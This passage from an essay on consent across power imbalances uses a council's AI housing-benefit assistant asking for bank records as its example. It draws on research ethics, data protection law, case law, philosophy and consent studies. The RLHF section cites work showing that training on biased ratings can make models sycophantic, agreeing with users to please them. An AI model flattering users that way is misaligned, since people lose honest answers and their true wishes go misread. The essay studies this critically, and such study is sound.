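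*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result that is closer to the housing system's situation. Its simulated users repeatedly choose among options and learn from the outcomes, while an observer sees only the choices. Some users misperceive the outcomes in a fixed way. For every such user, there is an unbiased user in a different environment who behaves identically, and in simulations even the best possible classifier did no better than guessing at telling the two apart.

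The observer can better detect confirmation bias, in which users ignore results that contradict what they already believe, by making an option fail several times in a row and seeing who gives up on it. In the simulations, this distinguished biased from unbiased users after 16 to 27 rounds, though the same test can be useless for detecting a fixed bias. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real people, and they would prohibit all fabricated outcomes. Secretly inventing penalties to find out which claimants were afraid would be worse than a council reading their bank records.

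The main reply to these results is that the housing system can use more than people's answers. It can use information about whether the benefit rules require the records, whether the claimant is behind on her rent, and what the council has told her about missing evidence. It can also reasonably assume that people fear losing their homes and that this fear makes them less likely to refuse. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but modest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves observe that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which requires people to share assumptions of this kind.

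Rough knowledge of the pressure may be enough to discount a yes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their goals from their behaviour. Treating a systematically biased person as merely inconsistent sometimes led to worse conclusions than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial estimate. But they found evidence that knowing the type of bias, but not its exact strength, gave better results than treating it as inconsistency.

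The difference matters for the housing claim because a system that regarded frightened people as erratic would discount their noes as well as their yeses. If it knows that fear pushes them toward yes, it can discount only the yes. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β, which means assuming too little inconsistency, is particularly harmful when inferring what people want.

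Recent work on training language models raises the same problem on a larger scale. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these ratings express no real preference, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion. They propose checking whether someone gives the same answer at different times and to different wordings. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

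But consistency would be a poor test for the frightened claimant. If she is afraid every time the council asks, she will say yes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that a rater who always misunderstands a question the same way will also look consistent.

Raters can be under pressure too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they are often contractors or crowdworkers in closely managed systems, and says researchers should test whether these conditions affect their ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which raters favour answers that agree with the user, and finds that the direction of their average bias determines which way training shifts the model. By the same logic, training the housing system on claimants' agreement would teach it that claimants like being asked for bank records.

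Inexperience can also make a yes harder to interpret. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still working out how to get what they want. It proves that some methods can learn their preferences under certain conditions, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A woman making her first claim may not yet know what sharing her records will lead to, so her first answer could be a poor guide to what she wants even if she isn't afraid.

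Outside knowledge also describes claimants in general better than it describes the one who is writing. If the system learns that people behind on their rent often agree reluctantly, it will discount a yes from one who is willing as heavily as a yes from one who is frightened. The council could improve the general estimate by asking people whose claims it has already paid whether they would share the same records for the same purpose. They would have less to lose by refusing, though some might still worry about their next claim.

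## The case for protections that agreement cannot waive

The council may never be able to tell which claimants are frightened, but it could limit what its system does with anyone's bank records, whatever they agree to. Minimum wage laws work this way. In Britain, an employer can't lawfully pay a worker less than the minimum even if she offers to accept less, and no court has to find out whether she was desperate or simply liked the job.

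Defenders of these protections think some relationships are too unequal for agreement alone to make an act permissible, however sincere it sounds. They might therefore accept that 90% of claimants are willing and still want the system to require something besides their agreement, such as a rule that requires the records or approval from someone with no stake in the answer.

### Threats, rewards and authority

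Research ethics takes much of its vocabulary from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces it in *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission wrote it after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers tracked syphilis in poor black men and withheld an effective treatment long after it became generally available.

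The commission held that consent to research is valid only if the person gives it voluntarily, free of coercion and undue influence. It defined coercion as an overt threat of harm, made intentionally to get someone to comply, and undue influence as an excessive or improper reward or other improper overture. A reward that is normally acceptable can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. In Gordon's example, $20 for a two-hour survey is unlikely to sway an affluent executive but might sway a single mother struggling to feed her children.

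The line between coercion and undue influence is blurry. One of the commission's examples of undue influence, threatening to withdraw health services from someone entitled to them, fits its own definition of coercion. The commission also admitted that nobody can say exactly where justifiable persuasion ends. But it said that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from people with authority or commanding influence who urge a course of action, especially when a refusal might bring sanctions.

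Limited evidence from Chinese cancer trials fits this. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found few signs that anyone threatened patients, but found reports of doctors and relatives pressing patients to join and of investigators overstating the benefits. The review covered only six papers, four of which relied mainly on expert opinion.

The housing system makes no overt threat and offers no improper reward, so by the commission's definition it doesn't coerce the claimant. But it requests her agreement on behalf of a council that can reject her claim, and the commission expected unjustifiable pressure in such situations.

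Gordon describes prisoners and soldiers as institutionally vulnerable because they are under the formal authority of people whose goals may differ from theirs. Researchers should insulate them from the hierarchy, for instance by having someone other than the investigator approach them. If that is impossible, it may be right to exclude people who can't choose voluntarily. Gordon distinguishes this from deferential vulnerability, which comes from informal authority. That authority may rest on class, race, gender or knowledge, as a doctor's authority over a patient does. Here it may help to seek consent while the person the patient defers to is absent.

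An AI system can have either kind of authority. The housing system has the council's formal authority behind it, whereas users may defer to a general-purpose assistant even though it can't penalise them. Gordon's remedy for deference is awkward to apply to such an assistant because it can't be absent when it asks a question, so someone else would have to ask the question.

### When a patient's own doctor asks

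Guidelines on medical research deal with a similar problem when doctors invite their own patients to join a study. A patient may worry that refusing will disappoint her doctor or affect her care. *Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent* (Dekking, van der Graaf and van Delden, 2014) reviews eight guidelines that propose safeguards. Some safeguards bring in an independent person, such as a research nurse or a counsellor, to invite the patient or explain the study. Others have the doctor tell the patient that she may refuse or withdraw without harm to her care.

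Dekking and colleagues think both approaches are valuable but neither is enough. A research nurse may have recruitment targets, and her job may depend on completing trials. She often looks after the patients she recruits, so they can come to depend on her too. Patients may also doubt her independence if their doctor or hospital chose her. A counsellor may lack medical expertise, and few hospitals could train enough of them. Perhaps most importantly, the doctor usually finds out what the patient decided. A doctor who both treats a patient and runs the trial has to know whether she joined, so the patient may still agree against her wishes.

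Telling patients their rights also has limits. Dekking and colleagues cite a review that found that at least 75% of research participants generally know they can withdraw. They also cite a study of an HIV trial in Haiti. The participants understood the trial well, but 11% gave answers suggesting that their consent was involuntary, such as that a volunteer is someone who has made an irreversible commitment to stay.

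They propose combining the two approaches. A nurse should normally obtain the consent and stress that it is voluntary, even when the doctor is the best person to explain the study. Both should disclose any interest they have in the research, and the patient should be able to bring in a trained, independent counsellor. Nobody had tested this combination when they wrote, and they thought researchers still needed to find out whether patients feel pressured to accept their own doctor's invitation. They also insist that dependence alone is not undue influence, since a patient may want to make the decision with a doctor she trusts.

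If the council set up a second chatbot to collect permissions, claimants would have little reason to think it independent, just as patients have little reason to think some research nurses are. But software may have one advantage over a hospital. A doctor running a trial can't avoid learning who joined, whereas a council that asks to use claimants' records to improve its service can store each answer where neither the claims system nor the official deciding the claim can access it. Claimants would still have to believe that the council had done this, and the Haitian study suggests that telling them might not be enough.

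### Rules for prisoners and public authorities

Some laws restrict what the stronger party may do even when the weaker party consents. HHS's *Common Rule Subpart C* covers research on prisoners that HHS conducts or supports. Researchers may study crime and imprisonment, or prisons as institutions, if the risk is minimal. They may also study conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis, and practices that are reasonably likely to improve the participants' own health or well-being. Apart from a few exemptions and a waiver for some epidemiological research, HHS may not support any other research on prisoners, even if a prisoner wants to take part. For example, it presumably could not support testing the safety of a new painkiller on healthy prisoners.

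Even permitted research needs the approval of a review board that includes a prisoner or a prisoners' representative, and most of the other members must have no connection with the prison. The board has to check that the advantages of taking part, compared with ordinary prison life, are not so great that prisoners can't properly weigh the risks. Parole boards must ignore participation, and researchers must tell prisoners this in advance. The risks must be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept.

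The council could make a similar comparison with people whose claims it has already paid. If most of them refuse to share five years of transactions, the council has a good reason not to ask this of claimants who are still waiting.

The prisoner rules leave gaps because they depend on who pays for the research. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) describes the American system as a patchwork that is hard to apply, particularly to prisoners.

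European data protection law bears more directly on the housing claim. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, but according to an explanatory passage in the regulation, it should not be a valid ground where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) advise public authorities that other grounds will usually suit them better. They give employers similar advice because staff are unlikely to be able to refuse without "the fear or real risk" of suffering for it, which means that fear counts even if the employer would never have punished anyone.

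The Board accepts consent when people can refuse without being penalized. An employer may film part of an office if staff who object get equivalent desks elsewhere. Two public bodies may merge a landowner's files with her agreement, as long as they would still process her permits separately if she refused.

Britain's version of the GDPR has the same passage about imbalance, so the claimant's "ok, whatever you need" may have no legal effect. If the benefit rules require her records, the council would probably rely on its legal duties instead of her consent. Discounting her consent therefore protects her less than it seems to, because the council wouldn't have to accept her refusal either. Her protection would then come from limits on what the council may read. The Board holds that even consent can't justify collecting data that is unnecessary for the stated purpose. By that standard, the council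 shouldn't collect transactions it doesn't need, even if she offers them.

Companies can have this kind of power too. *Power imbalance*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is for services that make users either accept personalised advertising or pay to avoid it. The ICO counts users' reliance on a service and the difficulty of leaving it among the possible causes of an imbalance. Someone who switches might lose all her past chats, for example. An AI assistant that holds years of a person's notes and conversations would be just as hard to leave, though the ICO was not writing about AI assistants. Where the imbalance is clear, the ICO suggests offering a way to use the service without consenting or paying.

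### Capable adults who cannot choose freely

Lewis criticises the English High Court's power to protect adults who have the mental capacity to decide. That power owes much of its present form to the court's 2005 judgment in *A Local Authority v MA & Ors*, which lawyers call *Re SA*. SA was a profoundly deaf young woman about to turn 18. She communicated in British Sign Language, which neither of her parents could use. She understood what marriage was and expected her parents to choose a husband for her, probably from Pakistan, but she wanted the final say and to keep living in her home town. A psychologist tried and failed to explain to her that immigration rules might keep a husband out of the country. Her local authority feared that her family would take her to Pakistan and marry her to a stranger against her wishes.

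The judge, Mr Justice Munby, held that the court could protect a vulnerable adult who had mental capacity if it reasonably believed that she was under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason unable to choose freely or give real consent. His examples of other reasons include misinformation, tiredness, shock and pain, so the court can act even if nobody has done anything wrong. He also warned that very little pressure may be enough when a parent or a dominating relative appeals to affection or duty.

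Munby's order was meant to ensure that SA received proper information about any specific marriage, in a form she could understand, before she entered into it. It did not forbid her to marry. The Court of Appeal later upheld the power, and the Law Gazette's *High Court*, a note on that appeal, describes part of the power's purpose as "enhancing or liberating" the autonomy of vulnerable adults.

Courts can also use the power against what a person says she wants, as the High Court did in *Wakefield Metropolitan District Council v FH & Ors* (2024). FH was 81, lived in a care home, and had the capacity to decide whom to see. Staff had needed to step in to stop her husband from abusing her. She told the judge that she loved him and wanted to be with him, and that she found the supervision of his visits intrusive. An agreed order let the visits continue only with someone else present, and the plan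 was for a supervisor to sit at the door or just outside it. The order restrained only the husband, but FH had to put up with the supervisor too.

### Whether somebody has to do wrong

The Belmont commission's definition of coercion requires someone to make a threat, while Munby was prepared to find that consent was not genuine even if nobody was to blame. Philosophers disagree in a similar way. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that having few options does not make a person's choice involuntary if the people who limited those options acted within their rights. Serena Olsaretti argued in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, whoever or whatever is responsible. On this view, a woman who stays in a city because she would die crossing the desert around it does not stay voluntarily,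 even though nobody is stopping her from leaving.

Both views face a problem as accounts of consent, because a lack of acceptable alternatives doesn't always invalidate consent. A patient with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery, yet she can surely give a surgeon permission to operate.

Suppose a man threatens to beat his sister unless she lends her car to a neighbour. The neighbour, who knows nothing about the threat, asks politely and she says yes. He has done nothing wrong, but it is hard to believe that she has really given him permission. Someone who thinks consent fails only through wrongdoing can reply that the brother did wrong. That seems right, but it means an asker's good behaviour doesn't guarantee valid consent. The asker also has to consider what other people may have done to the person being asked.

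An AI system that people fear even though it makes no threats is often in the neighbour's position. If only wrongdoing can invalidate consent, the frightened claimant's consent is valid unless someone has wronged her. The council may have done so, perhaps by wrongly implying that claims fail without bank records. The system may also wrong her itself. If it has good reason to think that she agreed because of a false belief, and it reads her records without correcting her, it takes advantage of her mistake. The neighbour could honestly plead ignorance, which is harder for a system that has access to the benefit rules.

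If consent is invalid when a person has no acceptable alternative, its validity depends on whether the claimant could refuse and still pay her rent, however the system behaves. A claimant who wrongly believes she would lose her home by refusing has an acceptable alternative but doesn't know it. Her agreement is invalid if we judge it by her beliefs, but if we judge it only by her real options, it is invalid only when her fear is correct, which is when she most needs the system to go ahead.

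Data protection law suggests a way to resolve this. If she can't get the benefit without the records, the benefit rules may justify reading them, so there is no need to treat her agreement as a free choice. If the records are optional, either view could accept her agreement, provided the system has told her they are optional and she believes it.

Nozick and Olsaretti disagree about offers to people in need. Suppose an assistant offers a user £20 to let the company that runs it keep her conversations, and she accepts because she has no other way to buy food. Nozick would call her choice voluntary, since the company didn't make her poor and is presumably entitled to make the offer, but Olsaretti would not. An assistant that can't tell which of them is right has some reason not to rely on her agreement, at least if keeping the conversations could seriously harm her.

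### What protection can take away

Withdrawing the offer would keep her conversations private but leave her hungry. The main objection to protections that agreement can't waive is that they take options away from people who already have few. The Belmont commission recognised this problem in prison research. Respect for prisoners seems to require both letting them volunteer and protecting them from pressure to do so, which the commission called a dilemma.

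Leaving vulnerable people out of research can also harm them in ways nobody foresees. Gordon describes how hospitals flushed premature babies' lines with solutions containing benzyl alcohol, a preservative that is safe for adults. Researchers had tested it on adult animals but not newborn ones. Premature babies could not break it down properly, and 16 died. When one intensive care unit stopped using it, the death rate among its smallest babies fell from 81% to 46%.

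An AI system that refused to act for anyone who depended on it would harm people who struggle with forms, because they would have to fill them in alone. It would also need a rule for deciding who counts as dependent, and Gordon is wary of labelling whole groups as vulnerable. A student who has run out of beer money and a mother who can't feed her children are both short of cash, but payment for taking part in research puts very different pressure on them.

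The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that a safeguard doesn't have to exclude the person from the decision. It can apply to the procedure, as it did for SA, who could marry once she had received an explanation she understood. It can also apply to the act, as when the European Data Protection Board rules out collecting unnecessary data from anybody. These limits restrict whoever is asking for agreement, so they are less open to the charge than a rule about what claimants may do.

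This answers much of the objection but not all of it. FH disliked the supervision even though she could still see her husband. Limiting an act also disappoints people who sincerely want it, such as a healthy prisoner who would like to help test a painkiller. Defenders have to argue that protecting prisoners who would otherwise be pressed into volunteering justifies disappointing the willing ones. Their argument is most convincing when willing people lose little. A claimant who would happily have shared five years of transactions loses almost nothing if the system reads only the last few months, but the user who can't sell her conversations loses £20 that she needs for food.

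### Acts that need more than a yes

These laws and guidelines were not written for AI assistants, but they suggest some acts that an assistant might refuse to rest on agreement alone, at least when it made the suggestion itself and the person depends on it:

- Collecting more than the task requires. Here the assistant could simply decline, since a willing person gains nothing from the extra collection.
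- Using her information for a second purpose that benefits whoever runs the assistant, such as training a model. The council could wait until it has paid her claim, or keep her answer from everyone involved in deciding it.
- Accepting that she gives up a protection, such as the right to appeal or to have an official look at her case. Someone independent of the council should first explain what she would lose.
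- Gaining more control for itself, such as permanent access to her bank account. The assistant would then be both the asker and the beneficiary, which is the position Dekking and colleagues want doctors to avoid, so a person with no stake in the answer should obtain the consent.
- Doing something serious that is hard to undo, such as ending her tenancy. A yes might be enough if an independent adviser has checked that she understands the consequences and has somewhere else to live.

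Copying her address from an old form needs none of these safeguards. When a safeguard requires another person, the council has to make one available. If her rent is due on Friday and the only official who can approve her request has a six-week backlog, the safeguard has excluded her after all.

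## The case for making refusal easy before asking

Rewriting the request needs no extra official, so it creates no backlog. People who favour this think the council should spend less effort on interpreting "ok, whatever you need" and more on the question that prompted it. A system can hardly tell four claimants apart when they all send the same reply, but it can ask in a way that makes identical replies less likely.

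In the model of a pressured yes, discounting a claimant's yes takes as given what she expects to lose by refusing (c), how likely she thinks the council is to honour a no (q), and how far she defers to the system (w). The alternative is to lower c and w and raise q, so that her answer depends more on what she wants.

Even partial success would help. In the earlier invented example, if better wording moves claimants halfway from being under pressure to feeling free to refuse, c falls from 3.2 to 1.6 and q rises from 0.47 to 0.735. About half of the unwilling claimants then agree, instead of 90%, and the chance that someone who says yes is willing rises from 52% to 66%.

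### Why better measurement is not enough

*Consent across power differentials* warns that a powerful party can manipulate any sign of someone's wishes, even by accident. That is also a reason to distrust attempts to solve the problem by measurement. Suppose the council counts complaints about its request for bank records and rewords the request until the complaints stop. It won't know whether claimants are now content or have given up complaining.

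Kumar thinks this difficulty remains even if the stronger party has no selfish aims and cares deeply about the weaker one. Respecting people also includes giving them recourse, room to change their minds, and room to notice things they couldn't have anticipated when they agreed, so a single round of asking and agreeing is too simple a picture. Kumar suspects the only real solution may be to reduce the inequality itself, but doubts that anyone can remove it completely. Kumar leaves open how two very unequal parties could decide things together.

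Some commenters on the post object that a carer who gives up power over a child may also be abandoning a duty to look after the child. Another suggests letting the weaker party do more without permission and limiting what the stronger party learns about her. The council could apply both suggestions by letting people complete a claim without the software and by withholding information the software doesn't need.

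Asking people to be frank may not solve the problem. One commenter observes that powerful people who dislike sycophants still attract them, because the sycophants then also try not to seem sycophantic. Similarly, a claimant who reads "please answer honestly" may try to work out which honest-sounding answer the council would like.

### Room to think

Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, asked whether workers and shoppers could consent to the uncertain risks of nanomaterials. They argue that valid consent depends on having room to reflect on the facts and on how the relationship may be affecting the decision, drawing mostly on research about doctors, researchers and the people whose consent they seek. Doing what someone else wants can still be autonomous if the person has reflected on it and had a real choice.

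They identify three features of a relationship that affect this room:

- Dependency tends to narrow it. Someone who relies on the other party for the facts, and for help in understanding them, is badly placed to question them.
- Closeness can widen or narrow it. Patients understand more when they trust their doctor, but they may also agree to things in order to protect a long relationship.
- Shared interests give the stronger party a reason to help the other person decide well. Some conflict of interest can be useful too, because it prompts her to notice that there is something to decide.

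Spruit and colleagues conclude that a measure that improves consent in one relationship may damage it in another. Employees, for example, are often close to their employer but depend on it for their jobs, while shoppers are fairly independent of manufacturers, who are too distant to tell whether anyone understood the label.

They were not writing about software, but the housing claimant seems to face the disadvantages of both relationships. She depends on the council as an employee depends on an employer, and the system is as remote from her as a manufacturer is from its customers. Someone who has used a personal AI assistant for years faces a different risk, because she might agree just to keep things pleasant, and more information would do little to prevent that.

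Spruit and colleagues also point out that reflection can't make up for a lack of alternatives. A week to think is of little use to a claimant who can prove her income only with bank statements.

In *A Nonideal Theory of Sexual Consent*, the philosopher Quill Kukla (2021) argues that virtually no sex would count as consensual if consent required full autonomy. Kukla concludes that people need to support one another's choices, and calls this support scaffolding. In an interview from the University of Oxford (2026), Kukla gives examples such as partners agreeing in advance how either will signal a wish to stop, having friends to consult, and having a way to leave. A woman at a fraternity house with no way home and nowhere else to sleep has no way to leave, even if she can speak clearly.

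Kukla thinks scaffolding has limits. Two people of roughly equal standing can agree that one will take control for a while, if they have settled how to end it. A wife with no income who fears her controlling husband can't negotiate such an agreement with him. Kukla thinks no scaffolding is enough for consent to sex between an adult and a small child, or between a disabled person and a carer they depend on completely.

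Sharing a bank statement is much less intimate, and the council's power over a claimant is narrower than a carer's. But Kukla's point about exits seems to carry over. Kukla rejects the slogan "maybe means no" because people sometimes want to try things they are unsure about, and can do so more safely if they can back out. A claimant who is undecided about sharing her records could agree more safely if she knew how to withdraw them.

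### Steps that lower the pressure

An assistant should first check whether it needs the person's agreement, and not ask for it if it doesn't. If a council will read a woman's records whatever she answers, asking her permission confirms that refusing is futile, and she may remember this when a later question really is optional.

To reduce deference, the assistant can ask what the person wants before it recommends anything. If it needs proof of income, for example, asking "How would you like to show us your income?" gives the person less to go along with than saying "I suggest sharing your bank records." The assistant can still give its advice afterwards, when the person has their own preference to compare it with.

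A trial with medical students suggests that inviting people's views can matter within a real hierarchy. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 students each assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon told some students that their opinion was important and told the others to do as he said and save their questions. He later told each student to cut tissue without first burning it, which they had learned was a mistake. Of the students he had encouraged, 82% questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 30% of those he had discouraged. The trial had no neutral group, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. Challenging an error is also different from declining a request, particularly for someone who needs the asker's help.

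People who are afraid to refuse need a plain statement of what will and will not happen to them if they do. The statement can also make refusing seem less futile if it explains what the council will do after a refusal. General reassurance is less promising. Earlier experiments found that telling people they could refuse left them feeling no freer, and adding "but you are free to accept or refuse" is a known method of getting people to agree. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found that the phrase produced a medium-sized increase in compliance. The seven studies with a low risk of bias showed no clear effect, so the phrase may do nothing. In either case, there is little reason to think that it makes refusing easier.

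Giving people time to answer helps with fear and deference, because they can look up the rules or talk to a friend first. In *3 Ways to Make a Request That Doesn’t Feel Coercive* (2024), the psychologists Rachel Schlund and Vanessa Bohns and the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers advise managers to tell employees to think about a request and reply the next day. They also recommend email, since people can redraft a refusal until they are happy with it. An AI assistant usually communicates in writing, but the claimant loses much of the benefit if her claim stops until she replies.

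If she fears the council itself, someone with no stake in the answer could ask her instead, as medical guidelines propose for doctors who recruit their own patients. Otherwise the assistant can at least tell her where to get independent advice.

Finally, the assistant can make what it does reversible. Hine's *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems* models consent to AI on the sexual consent rules that American universities teach. Under these rules, people agree to a specific activity, must be asked again if the activity changes, and can withdraw at any time. Hine's technical precedent is Dynamic Consent, an approach from biomedical research in which participants use an online interface to change individual choices and ask the researchers questions. The council could offer a similar page that lists what the system has read and lets the claimant stop it.

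Withdrawing agreement helps only if the effects of agreeing also stop. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) argues that people can't meaningfully withdraw data from a model after training, because its influence is very hard to remove, even by retraining. Likewise, an official who has seen a claimant's payments to a debt collector can't forget them. The housing system could show the claimant the income figures it has extracted and let her withdraw them before any official sees them.

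### Giving people words for no

The best-tested of these steps is also one of the easiest. In *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024), experimenters asked students to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenters could take them out of the room and "check for some things". They told some students that they could refuse if they wanted to, and others that they could refuse by saying "I'd rather not." They told both groups that refusing would not affect their payment or their place in the study.

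| | Told they could refuse | Given words for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| First study (174 people): felt freedom to refuse, from 1 to 7 | 4.25 | 4.71 |
| First study: handed over the phone | 80% | 70% |
| Second study (323 people): felt freedom to refuse, from 1 to 7 | 4.51 | 4.83 |
| Second study: handed over the phone | 83% | 78% |

Students who were given words for refusing felt somewhat freer in both studies. They may also have refused more often, but chance could explain the difference in each study. In a pilot with 38 people, 58% of those given the words complied, compared with 95% of those who weren't. The second study used the same scripts but did not reproduce that effect. When Schlund and colleagues combined the two main studies, the result fell just short of statistical significance. If 80% of people comply after an ordinary notice, the combined estimate is compatible with anything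 from no change to a drop to about 63%.

This result is only modestly useful to a council that wants a yes to show that a claimant is willing. If just as many unwilling people agree as before, a yes is no better evidence of willingness, however free they felt. Schlund and colleagues suggest that a charity might welcome wording that makes donors feel freer without much reducing donations. Kumar's worry applies here too, since the council could adopt the wording, report that claimants feel free to refuse, and collect as many bank records as before.

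Schlund and colleagues think people usually know they may refuse but can't find a polite way to do it. They studied face-to-face requests because those are harder to decline, and they did not vary how much power the asker had. They suspect a script for refusing may not be enough for people with less power. A claimant typing to a council's software probably worries less about seeming rude than about her rent, and giving her the words "I'd rather not" won't help her know whether it is safe to use them.

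### The housing request rewritten

Suppose the council accepts either payslips or bank statements as proof of income. The system could write:

> To work out your housing benefit, we need proof of your income for the last three months. You can send payslips, or I can read three months of your bank statements. Your claim will take the same time either way, and choosing payslips won't count against you. If you'd rather not share your statements, you can reply "payslips". You have until Friday to decide, and we'll keep working on the rest of your claim. If you choose statements, I'll show you the figures before I send them to the council, and you can still change your mind then. Citizens Advice is independent of the council and can talk this through with you. Which would you prefer?

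Offering an alternative is probably the most useful change. A claimant who replies "payslips" keeps her statements private without having to refuse anything. "Ok, whatever you need" no longer answers the question, so someone who would say yes to anything has to make a choice or ask for help. She may still choose statements because she suspects the council prefers them, but the system has given her less reason to think so.

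Every sentence in the message has to be true, and the system can't ensure that by itself. The council must accept payslips, process both kinds of evidence equally fast, and keep working on the claim until Friday.

### Costs an assistant cannot remove

Critics can fairly say that the approach fails here, because the council decides the consequences of refusing and often the software can only describe them. If a claimant has no payslips and the rules require bank statements, no wording will give her an acceptable way to refuse. An accurate warning that her claim will fail without the statements may also frighten her more than silence would.

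A commenter on Kumar's post describes two ways to give a weaker party more power, which are to change what she is able to do or to tell her how to use the options she already has. An assistant can often explain her options even when only the council can change them. For example, it may know that the council accepts a letter from an employer. It can also report to the council how many claimants have no alternative. Much of what this position requires is therefore the council's responsibility, and training a more considerate model would not be a substitute.

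False assurance is a more serious danger. In the phone experiments, the people making the request also ran the study, so they could promise that refusing would have no consequences. A housing system can rarely make that promise on behalf of an official who has yet to see the claim. Suppose it tells a frightened claimant that she can safely withhold her statements, and the official then delays her claim for lack of evidence. The reassurance has left her worse off than if the system had simply accepted her yes, because she would then have sent the statements out of fear and been paid on time.

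Defenders should accept this and require the system to have evidence for anything it says about the consequences of refusing. If the council has not confirmed that payslips are just as quick, the system can say, "I don't know whether this would slow your claim, but I can find out before you decide." She would still be somewhat afraid, so the system would have to treat a yes as weaker evidence of agreement. Even a true assurance helps only if she believes it, and she has good reason not to if the council has misled her before.

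Asking again later can also become pressure. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* describes the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone refuses a large request and the asker immediately makes a smaller one. The asker seems to have made a concession, so the other person feels she should make one too. A system that asked for five years of statements and, after a refusal, asked for three months would be using this technique even if nobody had planned it. Starting with a small request is also risky, because people who have agreed to one find it harder to refuse a bigger one.

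The system can avoid much of this by asking once, for no more than it needs. If the claimant refuses, it should ask again only if something relevant has changed, such as the payslips turning out to be illegible, and it should say what has changed. If she agrees, it can later remind her that she may withdraw, in a message she can ignore if she is content. Her permission can also expire when the council decides the claim, so that a reluctant claimant does not have to ask the council to stop. A willing one would have the small nuisance of agreeing again the next time she applied.

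## The case for going by what the person would endorse on reflection

A claimant may hand over her bank statements because she stopped expecting any privacy from the council years ago. She may do so even if she could offer payslips instead, believes the promise she was given and has until Friday to decide. Better wording eases the pressure she is under this week, but it can't undo the effect of earlier pressure on what she wants. Some people therefore think an AI should go by what she would accept if she were informed, unafraid and dealing with the council on equal terms, rather than by her yes.

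Anthropic already applies a similar standard to reliance. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to foster reliance that isn't in a person's interest, but they accept the kinds she would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it unless she has said she wants to improve. Askell and colleagues don't apply this test to consent, but a claimant who writes "ok, whatever you need" is also relying on the system, to determine what her claim requires.

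One commenter on Kumar's *Consent across power differentials* goes much further. They would want a superintelligence to imagine being them as accurately as it could, and to correct this model whenever their behaviour departed from it. The superintelligence would then run the model with as much power as its own and negotiate with it as an equal.

Like the defence based on Mill, this approach treats a frightened claimant's yes differently depending on whether her fear is correct. She would refuse to share her statements if she knew that payslips would do just as well, but would probably still agree if the rules required statements. Under the discounting view, all that matters is whether she would share them if refusing had no consequences, so she would count as unwilling in both cases.

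But the answer depends on what the imagined version of her keeps. Someone as powerful as the council wouldn't be claiming housing benefit, and might not show anyone her bank statements. The exercise is useful only if it removes her false beliefs and her fear but leaves her need for rent money. The commenter's proposal has the same problem, since a model with the powers of a superintelligence might not reflect what the commenter wants. Another participant in the discussion points out that some people are very hard to model, and doesn't know how accurate a model would have to be.

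### Wishes fitted to the options

Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983) introduced the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that a person has fitted to the few options they believe they have. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so it is hard to use his opinion to justify keeping them from him, even though he would lose nothing if all that mattered were giving creatures what they want.

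Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), applies the idea to women in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. Nussbaum also cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, which the economist Amartya Sen has discussed. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, though widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Presumably nobody would have punished a widow for telling the surveyors that she felt ill.

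In the model of a pressured yes, a claimant who once valued the reading of her records at −2.2 would have freely agreed to it about 10% of the time. If she values it at 1 after ten years of officials looking through her finances, she would now agree 73% of the time even without any fear, deference or sense of futility. Removing the pressure doesn't restore her old preference, and reflection may not either. The host in Pettigrew's example endorses her self-denial when she thinks about it.

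Nussbaum accepts some adaptations. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks most people are right to let such ambitions go. Jayamma's case is different because she had stopped wanting something she had a right to. To make that judgment, we need an account of what people have a right to. Likewise, a claimant's indifference can't settle whether the council should be looking at her statements. Nussbaum is writing about basic political principles, and she wants governments to secure opportunities that people remain free not to use. By analogy, the council should offer every claimant a way to keep her statements private, and let her share them if she doesn't care.

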